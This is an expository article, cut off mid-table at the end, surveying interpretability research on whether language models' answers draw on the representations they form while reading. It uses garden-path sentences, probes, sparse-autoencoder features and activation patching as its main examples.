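# Gaps between how language models process what they read and how they answer questions about it

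## How a model stores what it reads, and how researchers test what it consults

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Training sets the network's numerical parameters, called weights, by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. A chat assistant answers the same way, one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text used to compute the next. When someone pastes in a contract and asks who pays for repairs, the network processes the contract, the question and the answer so far as one sequence.

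Language models don't always answer questions about a text from an understanding they formed while reading it. Experiments have found many cases in which a model analyzes a sentence correctly but bases its answer on something else, or doesn't put a fact together until a question requires it. These cases matter to anyone who treats a model's answer as evidence of what it took from a text. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what happens inside the network between the first word of the passage and the first word of the answer.

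### Tokens, layers and attention

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Nearly all current assistants use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends that vector up through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the passage through layer ℓ as

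$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each layer adds to the state it receives, so early information can survive to the last layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another. Each position produces a search vector, a key and a value (engineers call the search vector a "query", but it is not a question). Attention compares the search vector at one position with the keys at others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the state at the searching position. Each layer runs many of these attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel.

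Models that generate text from left to right also have a causal mask, which blocks attention to later positions. The states at position 4 can draw only on tokens 1 to 4, and they don't change as the model reads further. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) describes the network as computing a token's representation when it reads the token, with later tokens retrieving that representation through attention. In practice, software caches the keys and values because recomputing them would give the same numbers.

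A model's reading-time representation of a passage is the set of vectors it computes for the passage before any question about it appears. Because of the attention mask, the question cannot affect these vectors. A model that receives a contract before the question therefore cannot adjust how it processes the contract, whereas a person told in advance to look out for the repairs clause would read it differently.

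### One sentence and one question

Suppose a model reads the prompt "Mara put the key in the drawer. Where is the key?" and each word and punctuation mark is one token.

| Position and token | What its states can draw on | What they could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mara | "Mara" | a name, probably a person |
| 2 put | "Mara put" | an action, with Mara doing it |
| 3 the | the first three tokens | an expectation of a noun |
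| 4 key | "Mara put the key" | the thing put somewhere, location still open |
| 5–6 in the | the tokens up to there | a container is coming |
| 7 drawer | "Mara put the key in the drawer" | possibly a link: this is where the key is |
| 8 full stop | the whole sentence | possibly a summary of the event |
| 9–12 Where is the key | the sentence and the question so far | a request for a location, then for this key's location |
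| 13 question mark | everything | the probabilities for the first token of the answer |

The states at "key" (position 4) can never contain information about the drawer, because the drawer comes later in the text. If the model records the key's location while reading, it must do so at position 7 or 8. But the states there might hold little more than the words and their grammatical roles, and the network might connect "key" to "drawer" only at positions 12 and 13, when the question makes the connection useful. Both routes lead to the answer "in the drawer", so the answer alone does not show which one the network took.

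Training could favour either route. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested this with a task that can be solved either way. A small transformer receives a stream of random numbers, and at some positions it must output the sum of the sines of the previous ten. It can compute each sine when the number arrives and add them up later, or it can keep the raw numbers and compute all ten sines when the sum is due. Ordinary training produced networks that computed the sine of a number at that number's own position, where it was of no immediate use. Wu and colleagues then blocked the part of the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier states. In the version of the task where every position required a sum, the error rose from 0.0074 to 1.26, the same error a network would get by always outputting zero.

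On ordinary text, however, the same blocking only slightly reduced the performance of small models such as GPT-2. Most of the information in their states that was useful at later positions was a by-product of predicting the next word. The effect of blocking grew with scale and was no longer negligible in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. So one can't assume that a model has worked out everything a passage implies by the time the passage ends, or that it has left all of that work until later.

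*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested the consequences of the causal mask in 21 open models of up to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice reading comprehension. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came first, followed by the question and four options. When the question and options came before the passage, they averaged 54.5%, close to their score with no passage at all. Five worked examples recovered only about three points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the drop. Forgetting does not explain it either, because the models could repeat the options at least as accurately as when the passage came first. Models without a causal mask, in which every token can attend to every other, showed a gap of 0.02 points.

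This is the reverse of the contract case, because here the network encodes the options too early, before it has read the passage. The last position could attend to both the options and the passage, so the architecture did not rule out a correct answer. Ok and Lee argue that the model made errors because the states of the options contained nothing about the passage, which left the whole comparison to the final step. When they repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points.

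Repeating the entire prompt has a similar effect. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*) tested this on seven commercial models from early 2025 and found significant gains in 47 of 70 comparisons and no significant losses. One task gave the model a list of names, then asked for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%, since the second copy of the list could attend to the request in the first copy. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops had no effect. Repetition also made little difference when the models reasoned in writing before answering, which Leviathan and colleagues expected because such reasoning often starts by restating the request.

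### In context and in the weights

So far the text has been in context, meaning in the current prompt, where it has positions, states and a cache that attention can search. Suppose instead the sentence about Mara's key had been in the training documents and the prompt contained only "Where is Mara's key?" The model would have no position 7 to attend to. Training on the sentence would have changed the weights slightly, and whatever remained of it would be there, mixed with traces of the rest of the training data.

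Barez and colleagues review research suggesting that the MLP layers are a main store for facts of this kind. In that account, the layers work somewhat like a lookup table, responding to a particular pattern in the incoming state by making a particular addition to it. Barez and colleagues are cautious about how far this account extends, because a network can hold the same information in several places and finding an influential component does not explain how it works. Still, retrieval from the weights has to start from a pattern produced by the question's wording, whereas a model with the original sentence in context can in principle search it starting from any part of it.

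### Four ways for an answer to miss the reading

A disconnect between reading and answering exists when a model's answer to a question does not depend causally on an up-to-date representation, formed during reading, of the relevant information. For text learned in training, the trace left in the weights takes the place of that representation. The correctness of an answer is not enough to show whether there is a disconnect. A model that misreads a sentence and faithfully reports its misreading answers wrongly without a disconnect, while a model that guesses a key is in a drawer because keys often are may answer correctly despite one.

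A disconnect can come about in at least four ways:

1. The model builds the representation and the answer does not consult it. The states at "drawer" link it to the key, but the answer comes from general expectations about where people keep keys. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report something of this sort for sentences that first mislead the reader about their grammar.
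2. The model does not build the representation until the question arrives. The passage leaves behind words and roles, and the network assembles the key's location at the question mark. This can work perfectly well. But there was no earlier belief about the key for the answer to report.
3. The answer consults a superseded version. If the passage goes on "Then she moved it to the shelf", the states at "drawer" stay exactly as they were, link and all, and later positions can still attend to them.
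4. The model has stored the information so that only some questions reach it. It can say where the key is, and fails when asked what is in the drawer. The danger is greatest for facts in the weights.

More than one of these can be true of the same model reading the same text. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments that examine more than the model's answer.

### Probabilities and surprisal

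The least invasive measurement uses probabilities that a model already computes. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, −log P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model assigns "drawer" a probability of 0.6 and "shelf" 0.03 after "Where is the key? In the". Their surprisals are 0.51 and 3.51 nats. The difference of 3 nats means that "drawer" is about twenty times as probable as "shelf" under the model. A difference of 0.69 nats corresponds to a factor of two.

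String probability does not depend on the model's skill at following instructions or describing grammar, and it also reflects preferences too weak to change an answer. Ding, for instance, compares the log-probabilities of two strings that differ only in where the comma falls, which shows how strongly the model favours one grammatical structure over the other. The result depends heavily on which strings are compared. Hanna and Mueller measure a model's reading of an unfinished sentence by comparing two possible next tokens, such as "was" and a comma, and acknowledge that this misses the probability of all other continuations. Like an answer, a probability is an output, so it does not show which internal states produced it.

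### Probes, and why presence is not use

To look at the states themselves, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's hidden states. They run the model over many labelled sentences, save the states at a chosen layer and position, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are the numbers that the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. The model itself stays fixed. If the probe does well on new sentences, the states contain information from which it can predict the property.

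That result is weaker than it sounds, because the probe may be responding to something that merely correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that identifies the word and derives the category from it. In Mara's sentence, the state at position 7 carries the word "drawer", so a probe that identifies the right container may have found no link to the key. A fairer test would use sentences with two objects and two containers. Researchers also train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise.

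Even when a probe correctly detects information in a model, that does not show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used to initialize the networks.

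A more direct check is to remove the information and see whether anything breaks. If *w* is the direction along which a linear probe reads a property, then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

is the same state with that direction taken out. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to the language model BERT and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the model's word predictions.

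*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation for why training leaves a network full of information that it does not use. The training signal can shape a state because the state helps to predict the next token, or because later positions will attend to it. It can also shape a state for neither reason, because the same weights operate at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at the others. A probe at one of those other positions will find the result even if nothing downstream uses it.

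A low probe score is also hard to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that researchers commonly take a low score to mean that the property is missing, but a simple probe can miss information in a form it cannot decode. The probe's position matters too. A probe on the passage's states tests what information the model had before the question, while one on the question's last token may detect something the network has only just computed.

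### Features, indirect effects and circuits

A probe looks only for what the researcher had in mind. A sparse autoencoder works without labels: it is a second network that learns to break a model's internal vectors into recurring parts. In Hanna and Mueller's notation, it encodes a vector **x** and then rebuilds it:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

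The encoder matrix *W*ₑ maps **x** to a much longer list **f**, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder matrix *W*_d reconstructs **x** from the remaining entries. The two **b** vectors are learned offsets. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in **f**, so that only a few entries are active for any token. Each entry is a feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate it most. In a small model called Pythia-70m, Hanna and Mueller found one feature that is active at the ends of subordinate clauses and another that is active on the word "the".

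Features are easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, but they are not a fixed list of what a model contains. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. A feature can also be inactive where it should be active because a narrower feature is active instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" if "short" has its own feature. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

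To test whether a feature causally affects a behaviour, researchers choose a number *m* that captures the behaviour, say the probability of "drawer" minus that of "shelf", set the feature to zero, and run the rest of the network. The resulting change in *m* is the feature's indirect effect. Doing this separately for many thousands of features is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effect as *a* · ∂*m*/∂*a*, the feature's activation *a* multiplied by the slope of *m* with respect to it. This assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Averaging the slope over several intermediate activations makes the estimate more accurate.

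The components with large effects and the connections between them form a circuit, the part of the network that causally produces the behaviour. To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and see whether *m* holds up. It seldom does so completely, and Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. If the circuit for continuing a sentence and the circuit for answering a question about it use largely different features, the model is probably not drawing on its earlier analysis when it answers.

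### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a model's hidden states with states from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter chooses two similar prompts, runs the model on the first and saves its states, then runs it on the second while overwriting selected states with the saved ones, and measures how the output changes. If *M* is the chosen measure, *x* the second prompt and *S* the set of replaced states, the effect is *M*(*x*) minus *M*(*x* with *S* replaced).

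For Mara's key, the first prompt could be "Mara put the cup in the drawer" and the second the original sentence with its question. Researchers would then copy the states of "drawer" from the first prompt into the second. The patched states still encode "drawer", but the network computed them in a sentence about a cup. If the probability of answering "drawer" falls, the answer relied on a link to the key that the model had made at that position while reading. Ding uses a similar design, replacing the states of a noun phrase with states of the same words from a sentence where a comma has already made their grammatical role clear.

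If nothing changes, the conclusion is less clear. The model may have used only the word and worked out the rest when it reached the question, or the full stop at position 8 may have carried a second copy of the link. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that networks often have such backups, some of which become active only when the main component fails. They also distinguish two easily confused directions of patching. Putting altered states into an intact run tests whether the original states were necessary for the behaviour, while putting intact states into an altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. A state that has a backup can be sufficient without being necessary.

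Ok and Lee tried to restore the lost accuracy by patching their models' states for the answer options from prompts where the passage came first into prompts where it came last, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose by 6 points, which confirms that some of the loss lay in the states of the options. The gain was less than half of the 14.7-point gap.

Unlike probing, patching shows what information a model uses, but only where the two prompts differ. Exchanging a key for a cup does not show how the model represents Mara. The results can also depend on technical choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing how the output is measured or how the prompt is altered could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

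## Garden-path sentences: the structure a model builds and the answer it gives

A garden-path sentence opens in a way that suggests one grammatical structure and continues in a way that requires another. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, but "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" can fill that role. Psychologists used to assume that readers who got through such a sentence had dropped the first reading. Kiel Christianson and colleagues tested this in 2001 by asking people two questions about each of 24 garden-path sentences. According to the summary in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), readers correctly said that the deer ran nearly 90% of the time, but about 60% of the time they also answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?",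 which fits the reading that the grammar excludes. Adding a comma after "hunted" raised correct answers to this second question from 35.4% to 73.4%.

These readers may never build the correct structure, or they may build it but have the earlier reading interfere when they answer. Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023), in *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, favour the second explanation because of an eye-tracking experiment by Timothy Slattery and colleagues. Its sentences began "After the bank manager telephoned David's father grew worried and gave himself...", with "David's mother" replacing "David's father" in some versions. The word "himself" clashes with "David's mother" only for someone who has understood that she is the subject of "gave". Eye movements showed that readers had built the correct structure by the time they reached the pronoun. So people can analyze a sentence correctly and still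 answer a question about it from the wrong analysis.

Linguists label the deer sentence NP/Z. The reader expects a noun phrase (NP) as the object of "hunted", but the verb turns out to have no object (a "zero" complement, or Z). In an NP/S sentence such as "The guitarist knew the song was too long", "the song" looks like the object of "knew" until "was" shows that it is the subject of an embedded sentence (S). Inserting "that" after "knew" removes the ambiguity. People find NP/S sentences easier than NP/Z sentences.

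### Putting the questions to models

Irwin and colleagues tested four models of the BERT family that answer a question by picking out a stretch of the text. They used a third type of garden path, the reduced relative, as in "The player tossed the ball interfered with the other team". "Tossed" looks like the main verb, but the sentence means that someone else tossed the ball to the player. Across all questions and sentences, the models averaged between 78.5% and 82.8% correct, and 74 human participants averaged 82.1%. The hardest question asked what the subject of the main clause did. On ambiguous garden-path sentences, the models answered it correctly 2.5% to 32.5% of the time and people 32.3%. With "who was" before "tossed", the models scored 80% to 97.5% and people 84.2%. The models made the mistake even though they had the whole sentence available, since BERT has no causal mask and its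 states at "tossed" can depend on "interfered".

They also trained probes to detect the semantic role of each noun. In BERT-large, the probe for the recipient role gave the first noun an average probability of 0.10 in ambiguous sentences and 0.11 in sentences with "who was", although the noun is a recipient in both. Yet adding "who was" raised the model's accuracy on the main-clause question from 2.5% to 87.5%, so the probe's output at the noun was a poor predictor of the answers. This does not demonstrate a disconnect, because the information that corrected the answers may have been at other positions, and the probe was only about 75% accurate on ordinary text.

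Li and colleagues gave the 24 sentences from 2001 to GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa a few words at a time, in five steps, and after each step asked whether the man hunted the deer. If a model revised its reading at "ran", "no" should have become more probable than "yes" at that word. This did not happen in any of the four models. When the sentences had commas, only LLaMA-2 switched to the correct answer. They also trained probes to recover grammatical structure from GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large. By the end of a sentence without a comma, the recovered structure had shifted to the correct one in 16.7% of cases for GPT-2 and 45.8% for RoBERTa-large. GPT-2's wrong answers are therefore poor evidence of a gap between the structure it builds and the answer it gives, because by this measure the structure was usually wrong too.

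Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested three possible causes of the mistake. The grammar may be hard to revise, so they reordered the clauses to remove the garden path ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"). The wrong reading may also be plausible, since men do hunt deer, so they replaced the deer with a child. Finally, the verb could matter, because "hunted" implies that there was something to hunt, whereas "the boy washed" is complete because he can wash himself. They therefore wrote further sentences with verbs like "washed".

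Ten people answered each of the 456 pairs of sentence and question, reading the sentence one word at a time. Accuracy was 95.4% on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran, and 37.0% on questions about the tempting reading. Plausibility had a larger effect than grammar. In plausible sentences with verbs like "hunted", the difference between the garden-path order and the order without a garden path fell just short of statistical significance (p = .065).

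Models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families largely followed the human pattern. OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate, averaging 78%, followed by Google's Gemma-2-27B with 74%. Amouyal and colleagues note that this is surprising because the models had access to the full sentence and question, while the human participants had to answer from memory.

A yes/no question can itself suggest the wrong reading, so Amouyal and colleagues also asked the models to split each sentence into two. A correct response would be "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models scored above 90% on the reordered sentences, and all did worse on the garden-path versions. The probability a model gave to the correct answer to the yes/no question helped predict whether it would paraphrase the same sentence correctly, with an average AUC of 0.696 (0.5 means no relationship and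 1 means perfect prediction). The image generator DALL-E 3 made similar mistakes. Given "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", it drew a boy washing a dog, which it did not do for the reordered sentence.

These results suggest that part of the problem arises while the model processes the sentence, since it also appears when the model isn't asked a question. But an AUC of 0.696 is low enough that a model could still often paraphrase a sentence correctly and answer the question about it wrongly, or the reverse.

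### What a wrong "yes" measures

Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the correct answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "not necessarily". The sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting, and if a deer ran into the woods, it may well have been the deer. A model could analyze the grammar perfectly and still say yes. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question about a version of the sentence without the garden path. If the wrong answers come from a misreading, they should be rarer with that version.

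*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, makes this check possible. It tested 31 models on seven difficult constructions, including four types of garden path, and paired each difficult sentence with an easier version. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other constructions, which included clauses nested two deep. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for the garden-path version, then the easier version. OpenAI's reasoning models (GPT-5, o3 and o3-mini) ran at low reasoning effort.

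| Model | NP/Z ("While the man hunted the deer ran...") | NP/S ("The policeman saw the lights were off") | Reduced relative ("The chef hired last month worked overtime") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 / 27 | 45 / 53 | 65 / 98 |
| o3 | 49 / 37 | 56 / 76 | 95 / 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40 / 27 | 57 / 71 | 76 / 98 |
| o3-mini | 18 / 63 | 16 / 52 | 71 / 100 |
| Llama 90B | 25 / 20 | 29 / 42 | 39 / 87 |

On NP/Z sentences, four of these five models did worse when there was no garden path, so the misleading word order cannot be the main cause of their errors. A more likely cause is the reasonable guess that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer. People did slightly better without the garden path, with 19.1% correct compared with 13.3% with it.

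The NP/S questions have a similar weakness. After "The policeman saw the lights were off", the question is "Did the policeman see the lights?", and the expected answer is no. That answer is debatable, because someone who sees that the lights are off may also have seen the lights. GPT-5 answered no only 53% of the time even when the sentence contained "that".

Reduced relatives provide better evidence because the questions are clearly answerable. For the sentence about the chef, the question is "Did the chef hire someone?" Adding "which was" before "hired" raised GPT-5's accuracy from 65% to 98% and Llama 90B's from 39% to 87%, so the ambiguity accounts for most of the errors. Of the models in the table, only o3-mini shows a comparable effect on NP/Z sentences.

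Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy by 55 points on NP/Z sentences, 47 on NP/S sentences and 29 on reduced relatives. Written reasoning cannot change the internal states the model computed while reading the sentence, so the gain presumably came from what the model did with the sentence afterwards. It may also have come from applying a stricter standard to what the sentence implies, since GPT-5 still did no better on the harmless NP/Z sentences than on the garden paths. For many smaller models, turning on reasoning lowered accuracy on garden paths.

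### Features for two readings

Hanna and Mueller looked for the features inside a model that determine which structure it expects, then tested whether its answers depend on those features.

They adapted a set of 72 sentences, 24 each of the NP/Z, NP/S and reduced-relative types, and cut them off just before the word that resolves the ambiguity. For each sentence they also wrote two unambiguous versions by changing the verb. "After the politician signed the bill" allows both readings. If the verb is "rejected", which requires an object, then "the bill" must be that object. If it is "arrived", which cannot take one, "the bill" must begin a new clause. Their measure of a model's preference is

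$$m = p(\mathrm{GP}) - p(\text{non-GP})$$

where p(GP) is the probability of a next token that fits the garden-path reading (a comma for NP/Z, a full stop for NP/S), and p(non-GP) is the probability of "was". A comma after "the bill" closes the opening clause with the bill as something the politician signed, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller chose this measure partly to avoid the extra demands of explicit questions, which also affect yes/no judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical.

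The two models Hanna and Mueller studied, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B, adjusted these probabilities in the right direction when the verb changed. On ambiguous sentences, both models favoured the garden-path reading for NP/Z and the correct reading for NP/S, which fits with people finding NP/Z sentences harder. Hanna and Mueller left reduced relatives out of their main analysis because neither of the next tokens they measured was likely there. *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) found a related difference in two versions of GPT-2. Compared with a matched control sentence, surprisal at the disambiguating word rose far more in NP/Z than in NP/S sentences.

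They then estimated each feature's indirect effect on *m* and kept those with the largest effects. This produced circuits of 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S in Pythia, and 182 and 179 in Gemma. They labelled the features by hand because automatic labelling tended to miss grammatical patterns. Most features in the early layers respond to one particular word, and some of them influence the preference even though the word is irrelevant to the grammar. The later layers contain features for subjects, for objects and for places where a clause could end. An object feature that is active on "bill" makes the comma more likely, and a subject feature there makes "was" more likely.

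To check these labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features while the model was running. For NP/Z sentences, they turned off the object features at "bill", set the subject features to a high value, and moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" back to "signed", which switched Pythia's preference to "was". For NP/S sentences, turning subject features off and object features on switched the preference to the garden-path reading. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The interventions also reversed Pythia's preferences on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, so the features are not specific to the few sentences used to find them.

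The same kind of intervention reversed Gemma's preference on NP/Z sentences. On NP/S sentences, it removed the correct reading without clearly replacing it with the other. The probability of "was" fell to one in a billion, but that of the full stop rose only to 0.004.

When a sentence was ambiguous, Pythia had features for both readings active at once. Their average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and more than half of the features for each reading were active. A probe for grammatical relations also assigned a moderate probability to both readings. This is weaker evidence, because the probe gave some probability to a reading even when the verb ruled it out.

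If models keep both readings available, this might explain why garden paths disrupt them less than they disrupt people. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested that idea. In an earlier large experiment, readers of sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset" spent over 300 milliseconds longer on the disambiguating word and the two after it than readers of an unambiguous version. GPT-2's surprisal would predict a difference of about 8 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues used language models that build explicit grammatical analyses, called parses, and in which the experimenter can set how many parses to retain. If *S* is the set of retained parses, the probability of the next word *w* is approximately

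$$P(w) = \sum_{s \in S} P(w \mid s)\,P(s)$$

With fewer parses in *S*, the correct one is more likely to be missing when the disambiguating word arrives, which makes the word more surprising. Reducing the number of parses from 1,000 to 1 increased the predicted difficulty, but the prediction remained far below the human level, even when the researchers removed every parse consistent with the correct reading. They suggest that people must also be doing something else, such as reanalysis.

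### Repair, reanalysis and the follow-up questions

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) describes reanalysis as an effortful process in which readers revise their expectations about a sentence's structure when they reach the word that rules out the first reading. Some psycholinguists think readers instead repair the structure they already have. Hanna and Mueller turned this disagreement into a test for language models.

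In their terms, a model repairs its analysis if, from the disambiguating word onwards, it relies on the features it computed earlier for roles such as subject and object. It may strengthen some and ignore others, for example by keeping the subject feature on "bill" and disregarding the object feature. A model reanalyzes if it relies only on features that are neutral between the readings, such as those for particular words or parts of speech. It may then compute new features for the correct structure.

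Hanna and Mueller wrote two comprehension questions for each of the 24 NP/Z and 24 NP/S sentences, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, as Pythia did. Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions (40 of 48) and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions (34 of 48). It had also done reasonably well on two ordinary question-answering tests, so Hanna and Mueller could study how it arrived at its answers.

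They looked for the features with the largest effect on p(Yes) − p(No) and compared these with the features behind Gemma's next-word predictions. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z.

The features that most influenced Gemma's answers to the questions were unrelated to either reading of the sentence. Many made "Yes" or "No" more likely, and those that promoted "Yes" were often also active on expressions of agreement such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Turning the subject features up and the object features off had reversed Gemma's preference for the next word on NP/Z sentences, but barely changed its answers.

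Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma does not repair its analysis, because it hardly reuses the earlier features. The lack of reuse fits reanalysis better, but they found no new grammatical features among the influential ones, though they cannot rule out that some exist. Gemma answers most of the questions correctly. If Hanna and Mueller are right, it builds a representation of who did what and uses it to predict how the sentence will continue, but makes little use of it when answering questions.

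### How far the result reaches

Using p(Yes) − p(No) as the measure may have hidden some of the features that matter. Suppose a feature marks "the deer" as the subject of "ran". If the model uses it, the feature should favour "Yes" when the question is whether the deer ran, and "No" when the question is whether the man hunted the deer. These effects would cancel out when averaged over equal numbers of both questions. Features that favour "Yes" or "No" regardless of the question would not cancel out, and these are the kind that Hanna and Mueller found. Measuring each feature's effect on the correct answer relative to the incorrect one would avoid this problem.

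The two tasks also have different output words. Features in the final layers often promote particular words, so a circuit leading to a comma or "was" should differ there from one leading to "Yes" or "No", even if both use the same grammatical analysis. This probably doesn't fully explain an overlap of zero, because the circuits could still share features for subjects and objects. In an appendix, Hanna and Mueller compare Pythia's next-word circuits with the features that most influence their grammar probe. The probe outputs a grammatical relation rather than a word, but it shares 35% to 45% of the circuit's features in the layers that encode grammar, when chance would give almost none. Circuits with different outputs can therefore overlap substantially. However, the probe and the next-word circuit processed the same unfinished sentences, while the question prompts contained complete sentences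 followed by a question. Hanna and Mueller give no baseline for how much overlap to expect in that case.

A further difficulty is that the circuits are incomplete. Hanna and Mueller measure this by faithfulness,

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}\right]$$

where *m*(*C*) is the preference with only the circuit's features active, *m*(*M*) is that of the full model, and *m*(∅) is the value with all features turned off. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. Pythia's NP/S circuit scored 0.20. Its NP/Z circuit scored 3.48, which means that its preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's, probably because the circuit lacked many of the features that pull the other way.

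The finding about questions comes from Gemma, whose circuits were even less complete, with scores of 0.07 for NP/S and 0.23 for NP/Z. Reaching a score near 1 would require more than a thousand features, too many to label by hand. The lack of overlap between the strongest features for each task is therefore weak evidence about the many weaker ones, which together produce most of Gemma's preference.

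Interventions are better evidence than overlap. In a second appendix, Hanna and Mueller turned off ten features at a time and measured Gemma's accuracy again. Turning off features from the NP/S circuit left accuracy on NP/S questions unchanged at 83.3%. Turning off features from the NP/Z circuit changed the number of correct answers on NP/Z questions by at most one.

The features for reduced relatives, however, had more effect on NP/Z questions. Removing the ones that favour the garden-path reading raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.2%, and removing the ones that favour the correct reading lowered it to 60.4%. (The accompanying text calls the second change an increase, but the results table shows a decrease.) Both changes are in the direction expected if Gemma's answers depended on its grammatical analysis. They amount to only four and five answers out of 48 and could be due to chance, but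 they are a reason not to treat the intervention results as uniformly negative.

These findings come from one model with 2 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether they are specific to garden-path sentences. Researchers could test this by asking Gemma the same questions about versions of the sentences that include the comma or "that". If the grammatical features had just as little effect on those answers, the result would reflect how a small model answers yes/no questions in general, not how it recovers from a misreading. Even if Gemma's answers don't draw on its earlier analysis, other kinds of output may, since Ding found that a rejected reading continues to influence the text that models produce after a garden-path sentence.

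## Rejected readings and corrected statements that still influence later text

After reading a garden-path sentence, people are more likely to reuse the structure that the sentence ruled out, an effect psychologists call priming. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, tested this with sentences like "While the man was visiting the children played outside", but with a longer description of the children. Readers can at first take such a sentence to mean that the man was visiting the children. Participants then completed a fragment like "While the nurse washed". In the first of three experiments, 33.6% of the completions gave the verb an object ("washed the baby"), compared with 29.1% when the earlier sentence had a comma that prevented the misreading. They concluded that the rejected reading stays active, either because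 it leaves a memory trace or because readers never fully reanalyze the sentence.

Ding looked for the same effect in 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a model computes its states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", when the deer still looks like the thing hunted. Those states never change, but the states from "ran" onwards can represent the correct structure. Later tokens can attend to both sets of states, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which set will influence them.

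### Measuring the influence of a rejected reading

Each test pairs a complete sentence, the prime, with the start of an unrelated sentence, the target, which shares no content words with it. The main measure is how strongly the model prefers to treat the noun in the target as an object:

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the prime. The comma's position determines whether the nurse washed the baby or "the baby" starts a new clause.

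Simply comparing *L* after a garden path with *L* after the version with a comma would be misleading, because a model might learn from the first sentence that this writer leaves out commas. Ding therefore used several versions of each prime:

| Prime | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|
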